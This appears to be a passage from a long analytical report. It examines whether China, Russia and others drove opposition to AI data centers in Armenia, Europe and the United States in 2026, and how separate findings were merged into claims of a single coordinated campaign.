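Firebird opened on August 8, a little over a week after its July target. Armenia's technology minister had visited the site on July 29 and said it would start operating within days, according to *Minister says Firebird AI facility to open soon*. If the 35-day count began on June 24, July 29 was also its last day. No known report connects the delay to an earthquake, a power shortage or the false stories.

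There is no sign that the fabricated stories deterred the project's backers. Pashinyan attended the opening with the American chargé d'affaires and a deputy prime minister of Kazakhstan, where Firebird also wants to build. According to NVIDIA's *Firebird Launches CIS Region's Largest AI Factory in Armenia*, Firebird plans to have more than 70,000 chips in Armenia by the end of 2027, over 11 times the number at the opening.

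In the autumn, Russian state television and officials began to attack the data center openly. The state channel Rossiya 24 broadcast a long report about it, according to Times.am's *Россия 24-ի աղմկահարույց ռեպորտաժն ու Երևանի արձագանքը. Ի՞նչ է կատարվում Firebird կենտրոնում* (2026). Russian television channels had claimed that the site was for intelligence work. Davit Tadevosyan, by then Armenia's technology minister, called such claims speculation and asked for facts. He added that cars shouldn't be banned just because people can use them to commit crimes, according to PAN.am's *Minister calls Russian claims about Firebird AI politicized*.

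On October 8, Alexei Shevtsov, the deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council, warned that Western intelligence agencies could use the center against Russia and Iran. He also argued that American agencies could obtain any data on its servers, including the Armenian government's, because Firebird is subject to American law. PAN.am's *Firebird AI denies Russian claims about intelligence activities* reports Firebird's reply that its export license allows only civilian use. This addresses the charge of military spying but not his claim about access to data. American courts can order American companies to hand over data they hold abroad, although that is far from the unlimited access Shevtsov described.

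Two of Shevtsov's warnings also appeared in the summer's forgeries. The fake Iranian message accused Firebird of gathering intelligence, and the fake Gizmodo article predicted trouble with electricity. According to Sardarabad's *El centro de datos estadounidense en Armenia podría usarse contra Rusia*, Shevtsov said that Firebird's expansion to 300 megawatts could cause a power shortage. A senior Russian official was therefore willing to make these complaints openly, but the overlap isn't evidence that Shevtsov's office had anything to do with Storm-1516, since both are obvious complaints to make about an American data center near Russia and Iran.

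In the same remarks, Shevtsov questioned whether the United States or France would be a suitable partner for Armenia's next nuclear power plant. Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, also wants the contract.

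## Data center protests in western Europe and suspicions in Italy and Canada

By the autumn of 2026, western Europe had a large local opposition to data centers that a foreign government could amplify, which Romania had lacked in July. On November 6 and 7, campaigners in several countries protested under the name Stop Dirty Data Centres. Turki (2026), in *Action Against Data Centers Goes Europe-Wide This Weekend*, describes this as the first time opponents had synchronized their protests across the continent.

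### The November protests

Stop Dirty Data Centres, a coalition of more than 100 groups, wants an immediate moratorium on large data centers. On its website, it asks local, national and European leaders to pause construction until the public has decided democratically what it needs from data centers and AI. The European Commission, by contrast, published a plan in April 2025 to at least triple the EU's data center capacity by 2032.

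The website lists nine groups of reasons. Some are familiar from the United States, such as energy bills, water, noise and the small number of jobs. Others concern how the computers are used, including the effects of chatbots on mental health, surveillance, and the use of AI in war. The coalition also objects to the mining that supplies the hardware and to the lobbying power of big technology companies. A person could support the campaign without disliking AI, since many of the complaints would also apply to a data center that didn't run AI.

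Organizers announced events in 15 countries, according to ABC News' *Protesters break into Microsoft data center site in Amsterdam* (2026). Some were tiny, including a gathering of about a dozen people outside a data center on the edge of Berlin. Hillingdon Friends of the Earth, in west London, invited supporters to pose with placards near a construction site and expected to finish within an hour. A photograph in BNN Bloomberg's *Protesters break into Microsoft data centre site in Amsterdam* (2026) shows a protest in Warsaw, where protesters used one sign to complain about "AI slop" and another to claim that a data center uses as much water as 3,000 people.

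The Berlin turnout is a poor guide to German opinion. Over the summer, the digital rights group AlgorithmWatch collected more than 160,000 signatures against the government's plan to relax the country's energy efficiency law. By early November, more than 20,000 people had also emailed members of parliament about the plan.

In Italy, the opposition grew out of local committees. On October 10, more than 1,000 people and representatives of about 40 committees met in Milan for what organizers called the country's first national demonstration against data centers. They too asked for a moratorium and a national strategy for the industry. Internazionale's *Contro i data center* (2026) reports that opponents in Ireland, where data centers use a fifth of all electricity, tried and failed to stop construction in court. It also mentions opposition in France and Denmark.

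### The building site in Amsterdam

On November 6, several hundred activists occupied the site of a future Microsoft data center in Amsterdam, climbing the fences despite the police outside and stopping work for the day. Some climbed a crane and set off flares, while others sprayed slogans on the unfinished walls. Police arrested between 150 and 200 people, according to a Dutch news agency cited in eNCA's *Dutch activists invade site of Microsoft's planned data centre* (2026).

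A climate and justice group called Geef Tegengas ("Push Back") organized the action, and the environmental groups Fossielvrij and Extinction Rebellion took part, along with pro-Palestinian activists. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Activists occupy site of Microsoft data centre in Amsterdam*, notes that Microsoft has acknowledged selling cloud services and software to the Israeli military. Nathan Timmer, a spokesman for Geef Tegengas, complained about electricity and water but also about "AI warfare" and what he called genocide in Gaza. Some of the protesters would probably have opposed any new Microsoft building.

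Pure DC is building the 78-megawatt campus for €1 billion and has leased all of it to Microsoft. The Netherlands banned hyperscale data centers, the largest kind, in 2022. Critics say the project gets around the ban because on paper it is three smaller data centers.

Timmer said that the campus would use as much energy as all of Amsterdam's households. According to Gore-Langton, the Dutch newspaper NRC compared the campus's electricity use with that of the whole city. The two comparisons can't both be right, because the city's total also includes offices, shops and trams. The higher one came from a national newspaper, so wrong numbers evidently circulate in these disputes without foreign propaganda.

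### Google's site in Austria

Google is building its first Austrian data center on 50 hectares (about 124 acres) beside Kronstorf, a town of 3,500 people south of Linz. The first stage will need up to 150 megawatts, and Google says a full build-out could need 500, according to SOLID's *500 Megawatt für KI*. Politico reported that the site could use the equivalent of 7 percent of Austria's energy needs. That figure only makes sense for electricity and for the full build-out. Running at 500 megawatts all year would use about 4.4 terawatt-hours, which is 7 percent of the roughly 63 terawatt-hours of electricity Austria uses annually. The first stage alone would use about 2 percent.

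Few Austrians had heard of Kronstorf before June 2026. The country already had more than 50 data centers, but hardly anyone had cared about them until a few months earlier, according to WOZ's *Kronstorf ist überall* (2026). By autumn, about 400 people were marching through Linz and chanting about stolen water. The marchers, who included climate activists, communists and members of Omas gegen Rechts ("Grannies Against the Right"), wanted strict environmental and democratic rules for building data centers.

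Part of the dispute is much older than this sudden change, which might look suspicious on its own. APA-OTS's *Hyperscale-Rechenzentren* (2026), a press release from opponents of the project, says that an independent environmental ombudsman's office concluded in 2020 that the project needed an environmental impact assessment, but the provincial authority overruled it. The release adds that on September 23, 2026, the province confirmed that its 2020 decision was still binding, even for the full build-out. Residents who learn that their government waived an assessment of one of Europe's largest data centers have an obvious reason to be angry.

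On August 30, about 15 activists climbed onto the unfinished building with smoke torches and a banner, according to News.at's *Protestaktion gegen Google-Rechenzentrum in Oberösterreich* (2026). Their group, Rechenzentren Nein Danke ("Data centers, no thanks"), borrowed its name from a famous slogan against nuclear power. Attac Österreich, the Austrian branch of a network critical of globalization, published the group's demands and supported the protest. The activists wanted construction halted at Kronstorf and at every other planned data center in Austria. They also wanted the authorities to publish the plans and ban the training of military and surveillance technology in Austrian data centers.

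In November, officials held talks on the next major phase of construction. Noise, cooling water and electricity were still in dispute, according to Vindobona's *Dispute Over Noise, Cooling Water, and Electricity* (2026).

### Who was behind the protests

The organizers are easy to identify. Their spokespeople gave reporters their own names, and Friends of the Earth, Attac and Extinction Rebellion were campaigning on other subjects long before anyone protested against AI data centers. The Associated Press, AFP, DutchNews and netzpolitik.org do not mention Chinese or Russian involvement in their reports on the November protests. In its statement about Amsterdam, as quoted in those reports, Microsoft acknowledged that people feel strongly about the project and condemned unlawful acts, but did not suggest that foreigners were behind the protest.

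This is fairly good evidence that the movement did not need a foreign government to start it. It is much weaker evidence about whether one amplified it, because a reporter at a building site can't see who is reposting the pictures online. The American opposition was also genuine, and it still attracted fake accounts from China.

### The Italian article

Decode39's *Who is fueling the protests against AI data centers?* brought the American suspicion to Italy after the July reports. The answer "China too" follows in the headline. The article describes the accusations by Republican lawmakers and parts of Silicon Valley and cites Alethea's count of 700 state media mentions.

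It also reports that Lombardy, the region around Milan, has about half of Italy's data centers and more than 60 percent of the country's 500-plus requests for grid connections. A couple of hundred people demonstrated on July 11 in Lacchiarella, south of Milan, in an area with at least five overlapping projects. A council meeting in Travagliato, near Brescia, drew more than 300 people in person and about 800 online.

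This is evidence of Italian opposition, not of a foreign operation. Decode39 names no suspicious account, website or payment in Italy, and it acknowledges that nobody has accused a foreign state of orchestrating the Italian protests. It adds that what lies beneath the surface "is not entirely clear", but that could apply to any protest. It doesn't mention that the Tech and Tariffs operators had asked ChatGPT for content in Italian, though no known evidence connects those requests to data centers.

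The article also argues that the interesting question is why interference works, not whether it exists, but nobody has shown that it works. OpenAI saw no sign that the data center accounts it banned had succeeded, and Alethea did not try to measure impact.

Decode39 is more convincing on why the subject would suit a propagandist. In Lombardy as well as in Virginia, opposition to data centers crosses party lines and rests on practical worries about bills and jobs, so a foreign operation could use it to reach people who agree on little else. But the article has no evidence that anyone has done so in Italy.

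### The Canadian paper

The NATO Association of Canada's *Beyond the AI Boom* is even further from making an accusation. Its author is Dorigen Gray, a junior research fellow at the association, a Canadian nongovernmental group that is not part of NATO. The paper carries a disclaimer that the views are the author's own.

Gray starts from Canada's dependence on American companies. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control roughly 60 percent of the country's cloud capacity, and a 2018 American law, the CLOUD Act, lets US authorities demand data from American providers wherever they store it. Canada could reduce that dependence by building its own data centers, so a foreign campaign that turned Canadians against data centers would prolong the dependence. Gray writes that such a campaign "could include" exaggerated environmental or economic harms, claims that the government can't protect people's data,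 or messages that AI infrastructure is inherently harmful.

The paper describes a risk but names no campaign, account or post aimed at Canadian data centers, and it never mentions China or Russia. The motive it suggests is also odd, because the most obvious beneficiaries of keeping Canada dependent on American cloud companies are American. Beijing or Moscow might still want Canada to have a weaker AI industry, but the paper doesn't make that argument.

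People with different aims raise the same concern about American control as Gray, so a message's content is weak evidence of its source. Gray treats that control as a reason to build more data centers in Canada. Michelle Thorne, an organizer of the Berlin protest, lists dependence on American technology among the harms data centers do to Europe. Alexei Shevtsov, the Russian security official, used American access to data as an argument against the Firebird site in Armenia.

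### The EU's figures for 2025

The European External Action Service, the EU's diplomatic service, publishes reports on foreign information manipulation around the world. Its March 2026 report, EEAS (2026), covers 540 incidents in 2025 that involved about 10,500 social media channels and websites. The service attributes 29 percent of the incidents (about 157) to Russia and 6 percent (about 32) to China, and leaves the other 65 percent (about 351) unattributed.

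According to EEAS, the unattributed incidents still showed signs of coordination with networks connected to Russia or China. The service calls even Storm-1516 "non-attributed" but aligned with Russia, so the 65 percent may well include incidents that Recorded Future would call Russian.

The percentages also depend on where the analysts looked. They found 88 percent of the recorded content on X, partly because X's data is easier to get than other platforms' data. The service doesn't monitor every region or language, and it warns that its sample is selective. Its figures therefore don't show that Russia runs nearly five times as many operations as China.

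The report describes AI as a tool, which operators used in 147 incidents, or 27 percent, up from 41 in 2024. They used it to clone voices, translate articles and make cartoons, including at least 50 in which a Chinese network showed the EU as subordinate to the United States. The report's three main chapters describe no campaign against AI and do not mention data centers. They deal mostly with the war in Ukraine, elections and attacks on political leaders. The closest subject is energy, which Russian operations used before elections in Germany and Moldova to blame those countries' governments for perceived failures.

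The list of targets is also of little help. Operators targeted France in 107 incidents, Germany in 71, Romania in 14 and Italy in 11. The Netherlands, Austria and Canada are not among the 15 most targeted countries.

The analysts found that operators exploited real demonstrations throughout 2025 to make countries look chaotic. Pictures of activists on a crane in Amsterdam would suit that purpose well. The analysts also found a network of fake X accounts, apparently for hire, that boosted both Russian and Chinese material. If the same accounts promoted Russian and Chinese posts about a European data center, a shared contractor would explain this at least as well as a shared plan.

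However, the report's data end on December 31, 2025, so it can't be used to check what happened in 2026. That was just before the January posts about American electricity prices, about six months before Storm-1516 turned to Firebird, and before most Austrians had heard of Kronstorf. The report suggests only that data centers were not a prominent subject of the operations the service tracked in 2025.

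### What an absence of findings can mean

If nobody reports an operation, there may be no operation, or nobody may have looked. The absence of reports is stronger evidence against an operation when investigators were more likely to find one. Suppose an operation against European data centers initially seems as likely as not. If investigators had an 80 percent chance of finding an existing operation and report nothing, its probability falls from 50 percent to about 17 percent. If they had only a 10 percent chance, it falls to about 47 percent.

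In the United States, an AI company, a social media platform, a commercial monitoring firm and a university all examined posts about data centers. A similar effort in Europe would need archives of posts in Dutch, German, Italian and several other languages, and researchers who thought to search them for mentions of data centers.

Microsoft and Google employ analysts who track influence operations, and both have a strong interest in knowing who is attacking their building sites, so a large operation would be less likely to go unnoticed. A campaign big enough to bring 400 people onto the streets of Linz would probably have left thousands of posts for the analysts to find. A few dozen accounts like the ones Darren Linvill of Clemson found, which X suspended after two or three posts each, could easily have escaped attention in Europe, but they would not explain the protests.

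## How separate findings came to be read as one pattern

The suspicion that Decode39 brought to Italy had formed in the United States by the spring of 2026, weeks before OpenAI published its evidence of hidden accounts. It started from public articles. In April, the Washington Free Beacon collected pieces about American data centers from Chinese, Russian and Iranian outlets.

*China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026) quotes the head of American Edge Project, a pro-technology advocacy group, who cited the collection of articles as a sign that Beijing was "trying to talk us into handcuffing ourselves." The group's head inferred this strategy from articles that showed only what the outlets had published. Samm Sacks, a scholar of US-China technology relations, told Capelouto that Chinese state media were probably "riding that wave" of division over AI and had not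 started it.

### The report behind the letters

Most of the later accusations go back to one document, the Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026), published on May 18. Its author, Sam Lyman, had been an adviser to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. A few weeks before the report came out, according to Domino Theory, Bessent had attacked Senator Bernie Sanders for inviting two Chinese scholars to a panel on the dangers of AI. Lyman presents that panel as the culmination of a foreign campaign with three sources: state media, a network of left-wing nonprofits, and foreign billionaires.

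Most of the state media examples had already been reported. Lyman lists the same China Daily article on "skyrocketing" bills, CGTN video and RT coverage of proposed bans that the Washington Free Beacon had listed in April. Alethea used the China Daily headline again in July. Someone who read all three could easily count the China Daily article as three separate findings.

The report is strongest on the nonprofits. Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman living in Shanghai, funds a network of organizations that a 2023 New York Times investigation found closely aligned with Chinese government positions. The Times also found that groups in the network had supplied about a quarter of the budget of CodePink, an antiwar organization. In January 2026, CodePink published an article opposing American data centers. It named two Meta sites and presented the fight against data centers as opposition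 to a new Cold War on China.

But Lyman also writes that the network has spent nearly five years opposing American AI infrastructure. The examples from 2021 and 2023 instead criticize American limits on selling chips to China, and wanting China to have more AI chips is different from campaigning against AI.

The billionaires are Swiss and British. Lyman reports that charities with foreign ties have given more than $2 billion to American advocacy groups, but that total covers many causes. The American Energy Institute's narrower count is $39 million for 12 organizations that oppose data centers, about 2 percent as much. The donors were mainly Swiss, British and Danish. Lyman doesn't say how much of the money paid for work on data centers.

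Lyman also finds it suspicious that Sanders's bill for a national moratorium came 107 days after more than 230 groups had demanded one. Advocacy groups write such letters to get bills introduced, so a bill that follows one is little evidence of foreign direction. The report leaves the question of whether the three sources "formally coordinate" to the authorities.

### How the claim grew in June

On June 4, three Republican leaders on the House Energy and Commerce Committee asked FBI Director Kash Patel and the co-chairs of the president's council of science advisers, David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, for a briefing by June 18 on foreign influence. Sacks regularly hosted All-In, the podcast where a fund manager had said, according to NPR, that it was starting to feel as if China might be funding the opposition.

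The lawmakers relied on Lyman's report and on *Manufactured Outrage*, a report by Power the Future, an energy group that exists to fight environmentalists. In their letter, quoted in Gizmodo's *Republicans Claim Anti-Data Center Movement Is a Chinese Psy-Op*, they wrote that foreign adversaries had "engaged in a coordinated effort" to slow American AI. Neither report had established that. As Portuondo (2026) points out in *Republicans probe China's influence in data center opposition*, the reports describe funding relationships, overlapping messages and shared ideology, but don't show direct coordination between a foreign government and any particular American campaign. TechNet, a technology trade group, nevertheless welcomed the request and referred to the letter's "compelling evidence."

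The next day, industry groups gave Axios examples of posts from South Asia, Africa and Poland. The examples were new, but they showed only where some accounts were located. The African account's complaint about water pressure near a Meta data center in Georgia drew on New York Times reporting. One of the groups, the Coalition for Affordability & Prosperity, had asked the chairmen of the congressional intelligence committees to investigate.

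Unlike the earlier claims, OpenAI's June 10 report relied on the company's own account records, not on Lyman. It was the first substantial evidence in this sequence that people in China were posing as Americans to criticize data centers. OpenAI's claim echoed recent rhetoric from others in the technology industry, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says China-Linked Accounts Fuel US Data Center Pushback* (2026) noted, but OpenAI had far better evidence.

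Senator Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to the Justice Department on the same day. His letter cites two sources, Lyman's report and the 2023 Times investigation of Singham, and doesn't mention OpenAI (Cotton, 2026). The Washington Free Beacon also describes both the Cotton and House requests as based on Lyman's report.

Lyman had left open whether the foreign actors coordinated, but Senator Cotton described "a network of foreign actors, led by the Chinese Communist Party." Cotton also wrote that "various investigations have found" that the Chinese government funds Singham's network. Lyman's source for this is a Delhi police charge sheet in a case about an Indian news outlet. A charge sheet contains police allegations, which a court may or may not accept.

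### How the findings merged

Over the following weeks, commentators repeated OpenAI's findings in stronger terms than OpenAI had used. OpenAI had said that the operators probably worked for a private company with provincial government clients. *China-Linked Technology Companies Target U.S. AI Companies and Data Centers* (2026), a brief from the Washington think tank FDD, describes them as working "on behalf of Beijing." *How China Is Meddling in America's AI Debate* (Rosen, 2026) calls China "another extraordinarily influential force" in the dispute, although the report it relies on had found no sign of influence.

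An opinion piece in Stars and Stripes (2026) then cited OpenAI's report alongside those of the Bitcoin Policy Institute, the American Energy Institute and Power the Future, and drew a conclusion from all four "taken together." The four can't be combined that way, because OpenAI described fake accounts, while the other three examined who funds real organizations. OpenAI didn't connect the accounts to any of those organizations. Lyman also takes figures from the American Energy Institute, so even the funding reports are not independent of one another.

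By the time the New York Times published its article on July 9, Alethea's count of state media mentions and the Russian forgeries about Armenia had also become available. The Times opened with an article from a Chinese state newspaper, the comic strip from OpenAI's June report and a video about the Armenian site. It called all of them "examples of a push by foreign adversaries," in the passage that Slashdot reproduces. The next paragraph refers to "campaigns," but "a push" suggests a single effort. On July 10, HotNews wrote of one campaign by China and Russia.

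Lawmakers and think tanks then used the combined story. A July 21 letter from six House Republicans, published by the Office of Rep. Gooden (2026), cites OpenAI in a footnote and takes its main points from Lyman. Steidler (2026) called for cease-and-desist letters to China, Russia and Iran in a Lexington Institute commentary that used the Times's headline. The Heritage Foundation's *Is China Working Against U.S. Data Centers?* credits the Times with reporting the ChatGPT comics in July, which makes a June finding look like a separate finding. When X announced the 200 accounts in August, much the same burst of posts became news for a third time.

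### Whether several states exploit the same subject

The most modest claim is that China, Russia and Iran have all used the American dispute for their own purposes. State media articles, the China-linked accounts and Rybar's post support it well.

The pattern also makes sense as strategy. China is the main rival of the United States in AI, and Lyman quotes Xi Jinping saying in 2018 that the technology could help China gain the initiative in global competition. Every American project that opponents stop gives Chinese companies more time. The Washington Examiner's *Build the cloud here, or China will there* argues that anyone in Beijing would welcome a campaign that made Americans afraid of data centers. Russia has less hope of leading in AI, but it also gains from slower building by its Western opponents and from the quarrel over AI, whichever side wins.

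A motive alone doesn't show that there was much activity. Darren Linvill, the Clemson researcher who later checked X's accounts, told NPR in June that China's social media bots weren't posting much about data centers and that its state media seemed more focused on promoting Chinese ones. In a Straits Times article, which News Times republished as *China-linked influence operations tap US divisions on AI*, he added that most Chinese operations instead try to silence critics among Chinese people living in the West or target neighbors such as Taiwan, Japan and the Philippines.

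China also has some interest in American data centers being built. Global Times, a Chinese state tabloid, has written that they depend on electrical equipment from China. If so, Chinese manufacturers would lose some orders in a construction freeze.

The usual answer is that the operations are at an early stage. OpenAI says its findings matter because they show Chinese operators testing messages against AI infrastructure, even though the messages hadn't shifted opinion. Linvill also expects more operations from China, partly because getting caught has had so few consequences. The United States has indicted a few people in China, but it will never be able to arrest them. These predictions are reasonable, and investigators should keep looking, but predicted operations can't be counted among those already found.

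### Whether they use similar methods

Alethea makes the best case for a common method. It says foreign actors find a sensitive issue, post large amounts of content repeating what people are already saying about it, and let the division widen by itself. Russia, China and Iran have all done this with elections, protests and natural disasters. The description fits the China-linked accounts and Rybar's post.

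The single pattern fits the Armenian case poorly, because Storm-1516 invented its stories, while the Chinese operators linked to real local news. CGTN and China Daily didn't hide who they were.

The remaining similarity is the habit of repeating a popular grievance. Nearly every political campaign does that, as do the content farms in Bangladesh, so it is very weak evidence that two governments have been in contact.

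### Whether they act together or cause the opposition

The claims that most alarmed Washington go much further: that the governments coordinate with each other, that China pays American opponents, and that foreign influence turned Americans against data centers.

No published evidence shows China and Russia planning anything together about data centers. Lyman lists RT beside the Chinese outlets but describes no contact between them.

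Several people have claimed that China pays American groups directly. The Washington Examiner piece says there is "some evidence" of this. The most specific accusation came from Kevin O'Leary, a television personality investing in Stratos, a huge data center project in Utah. He said his staff had studied IP addresses and found two Chinese "cells," a nonprofit called Alliance for a Better Utah and a consultancy called Elevate Strategies. He told Fortune (2026) that China's role was "an irrefutable fact."

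An IP address shows roughly where a device connects to the internet, but it doesn't show who pays the device's owner. O'Leary had reportedly claimed that millions of dollars were coming from the Communist Party, but NPR found in the nonprofit's tax documents that its 2024 revenue was about $200,000, in line with the previous ten years. "We are certainly not a Chinese cell," said Gabi Finlayson of Elevate Strategies. O'Leary did not respond to NPR's requests for comment.

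Singham's network is a more serious case because the money is real and CodePink did criticize data centers. But proving that China paid for the opposition would require evidence that the Chinese state supplied the money and that a meaningful amount of it went to this issue. Several groups named in Lyman's report have denied any Chinese funding or involvement. Linvill couldn't rule out that China was quietly paying influencers or others, but thought it had no need to, because the people complaining were "real people with real passions."

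Timing is the main problem with the idea that foreign influence caused the opposition. Lyman's earliest example of a state outlet attacking data centers is the CGTN video from October 2025, months after local opponents had begun to block projects. Virginia has more data centers than anywhere else, so its residents had plenty of opportunity to form their own view. Lyman cites a Washington Post poll showing that support for new data centers there fell from 69 percent in 2023 to 35 percent in April 2026.

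By May 2026, at least 54 towns and counties had passed moratoriums. According to Roth, Gallup's March poll found that 75 percent of Democrats and 63 percent of Republicans would oppose an AI data center where they live. Jim Prosser, a former head of corporate communications at Twitter, told Axios that if Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, and Kathy Hochul, the Democratic governor of New York, agree on something, it is probably not a Chinese operation.

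Opposition to data centers kept growing while the foreign material was circulating, which is the best argument that the material had some effect. A University of Pennsylvania survey in early August found 61 percent of Americans opposed to new data centers in their area, up from 49 percent in February and March. In a YouGov survey later that month, 47 percent said that building data centers was bad for the country and 24 percent said it was good. Americans were also less supportive than people in any of the 14 other countries in a June poll by the British firm Public First. Rising bills and a construction boom could explain these results at least as well as a successful campaign aimed at the United States. The known fake accounts are a particularly poor explanation because hardly anyone saw them.

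By CNBC's count, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centers on November 3. Most of the measures proposed restricting construction, and the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Because the votes followed months of publicity about foreign propaganda, they can't show that the opposition came first, but they do show that it includes registered voters and not just accounts on X. The publicity apparently didn't persuade many of those voters that they had been fooled.

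Dina Sadek, an analyst at Graphika, told The Straits Times that there was no doubt authentic American actors were leading the online conversation. Sadek also expected foreign actors to keep trying to influence it before the midterm elections. Both can be true, since a foreign government can join an argument without having much effect on it.

### The charge that the reports discredit critics

Opponents of data centers say the accusation is a way to avoid answering them. Elena Schlossberg, an activist in Northern Virginia, told Axios that she knows the opposition is organic because people all over the country contact her for help. Tim Donaghy of Greenpeace USA called talk of outside agitators "lazy and insulting." Food & Water Watch, which campaigns for a national moratorium, dismissed the House letter as a disingenuous attack tied to big technology companies. Flavio Hickel, a political scientist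 at Washington College, told Fortune that China is a "comfortable boogeyman" in American politics.

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *You hate data centers* (2026), a column about protesters in Pennsylvania and elsewhere, accuses police and politicians of treating citizens as possible terrorists or Chinese dupes. Roth worries that this suspicion will spread from critics of data centers to critics of AI in general. Alethea found no foreign campaign behind criticism of biased AI systems, for example, but a company could still cite Alethea to dismiss such criticism. Some critics might then keep quiet for fear of being called foreign agents.

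One reply to this criticism is that OpenAI and X both called the debate legitimate, and even Lyman and Cotton wrote that Americans had legitimate or valid concerns. Researchers also can't be expected to hide a Chinese operation because a politician might exaggerate it.

This is a better defense of OpenAI and Alethea than of the people who used their work. In May, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum had said of the opposition that "it's not organic and local," and O'Leary had named individual Utahns based on evidence he never published. The Utah nonprofit laughed off O'Leary's accusation and made a fundraising video with a hammer and sickle, but other people might be more troubled if a rich investor called them agents of a foreign power on national television.

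The accusers have their own interests. Lyman directed public policy for Riot Platforms, which works in digital assets and AI infrastructure, before joining the Treasury. The Bitcoin Policy Institute mainly advocates for the cryptocurrency industry and says it has spent two years arguing for American leadership in computing infrastructure. O'Leary needed permission to build in Utah and agreed in June to shrink his project to a quarter of its planned size.

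Parts of the industry were also paying for messages about China. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*, which credits WIRED for the story, reports that Build American AI paid influencers to promote American AI and encouraged them to discuss how Chinese progress could threaten jobs, data privacy and national security. The article describes Build American AI as a nonprofit tied to a political fundraising group backed by major technology industry figures.

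That account gave viewers reason to ask whether American money, as well as Chinese, had paid for videos about AI and China. It includes no claim that the influencers blamed China for protests against data centers, and it has no bearing on whether OpenAI's findings are accurate.

### The investigations and the replies

When asked on June 4 whether he was worried that China was funding the opposition, President Trump said he wasn't, and added that "we do things to them." By September, he had changed his mind. Klippenstein (2026), in *Feds Target AI Critics As "Foreign Agents"*, quotes a September 14 post in which Trump described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers that only China was happy about. The post ended with a warning to "Traitors," among others.

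Two days later, the Justice Department issued a notice reminding the public of the laws on foreign agents. The main one, the Foreign Agents Registration Act, requires people to register if they do political work for a foreign government or other foreign principal. Klippenstein reports that the notice mentioned public demonstrations and warned that people who further a foreign power's propaganda or goals could be criminally liable. He concludes that it was aimed at critics of AI. The timing makes that plausible, but he acknowledges that the notice identifies no specific protests.

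The law firm Wiley, in *DOJ Reminds Public of Penalties for Unregistered Foreign Agents*, notes that criminal enforcement of foreign-agent laws had been relatively quiet since the previous year. Aaron and Hickey (2026), in *What's Behind the Justice Department's FARA Announcement?*, treat the notice as unusual. Under FARA, an agent must act at a foreign principal's request or under its direction or control. A resident who agrees with China Daily about electricity prices doesn't meet that definition, but a warning worded this broadly could still frighten some people away from a protest.

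The requested investigations have produced no known public findings, and it is unclear whether the House committee received its FBI briefing. The July letter from the six House members cites a June 29 Fox News report that the Justice Department had opened a grand jury investigation into Singham's funding of left-wing groups. Grand jury investigations gather evidence, and there are no known charges. Payment records, if prosecutors ever publish them, would be much better evidence about the network than anything in Lyman's report.

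Neither Beijing nor Moscow seems to have made an official statement about the accusations. The closest thing to a Russian reply is Rybar's post calling the resistance organic. The Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily published a rebuttal in English on June 30. In *Americans' Opposition to Data Centers Has Nothing to Do with China*, Gong and Hu (2026) argue that American politicians and companies blame China because they can't overcome public opposition by ordinary means.

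Gong and Hu write that none of the accusations "provide any evidence." This is a fair complaint about O'Leary but not about OpenAI, which described the operators' prompts and reproduced some of their posts. As support, Gong and Hu cite a June 12 WIRED article under the headline "China Didn't Make Americans Hate Data Centers" (it has also appeared with "People" instead of "Americans"). They quote Sadek's statement there that Graphika had not yet seen evidence of an organized or large-scale foreign operation, but omit the prediction that foreign actors would keep trying.

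Most of the rebuttal is about American opinion polls, blocked projects and rising electricity prices, much like the state media articles that started the suspicion in April. It came out on the last day of Alethea's study period, so it may be one of the 700 mentions.
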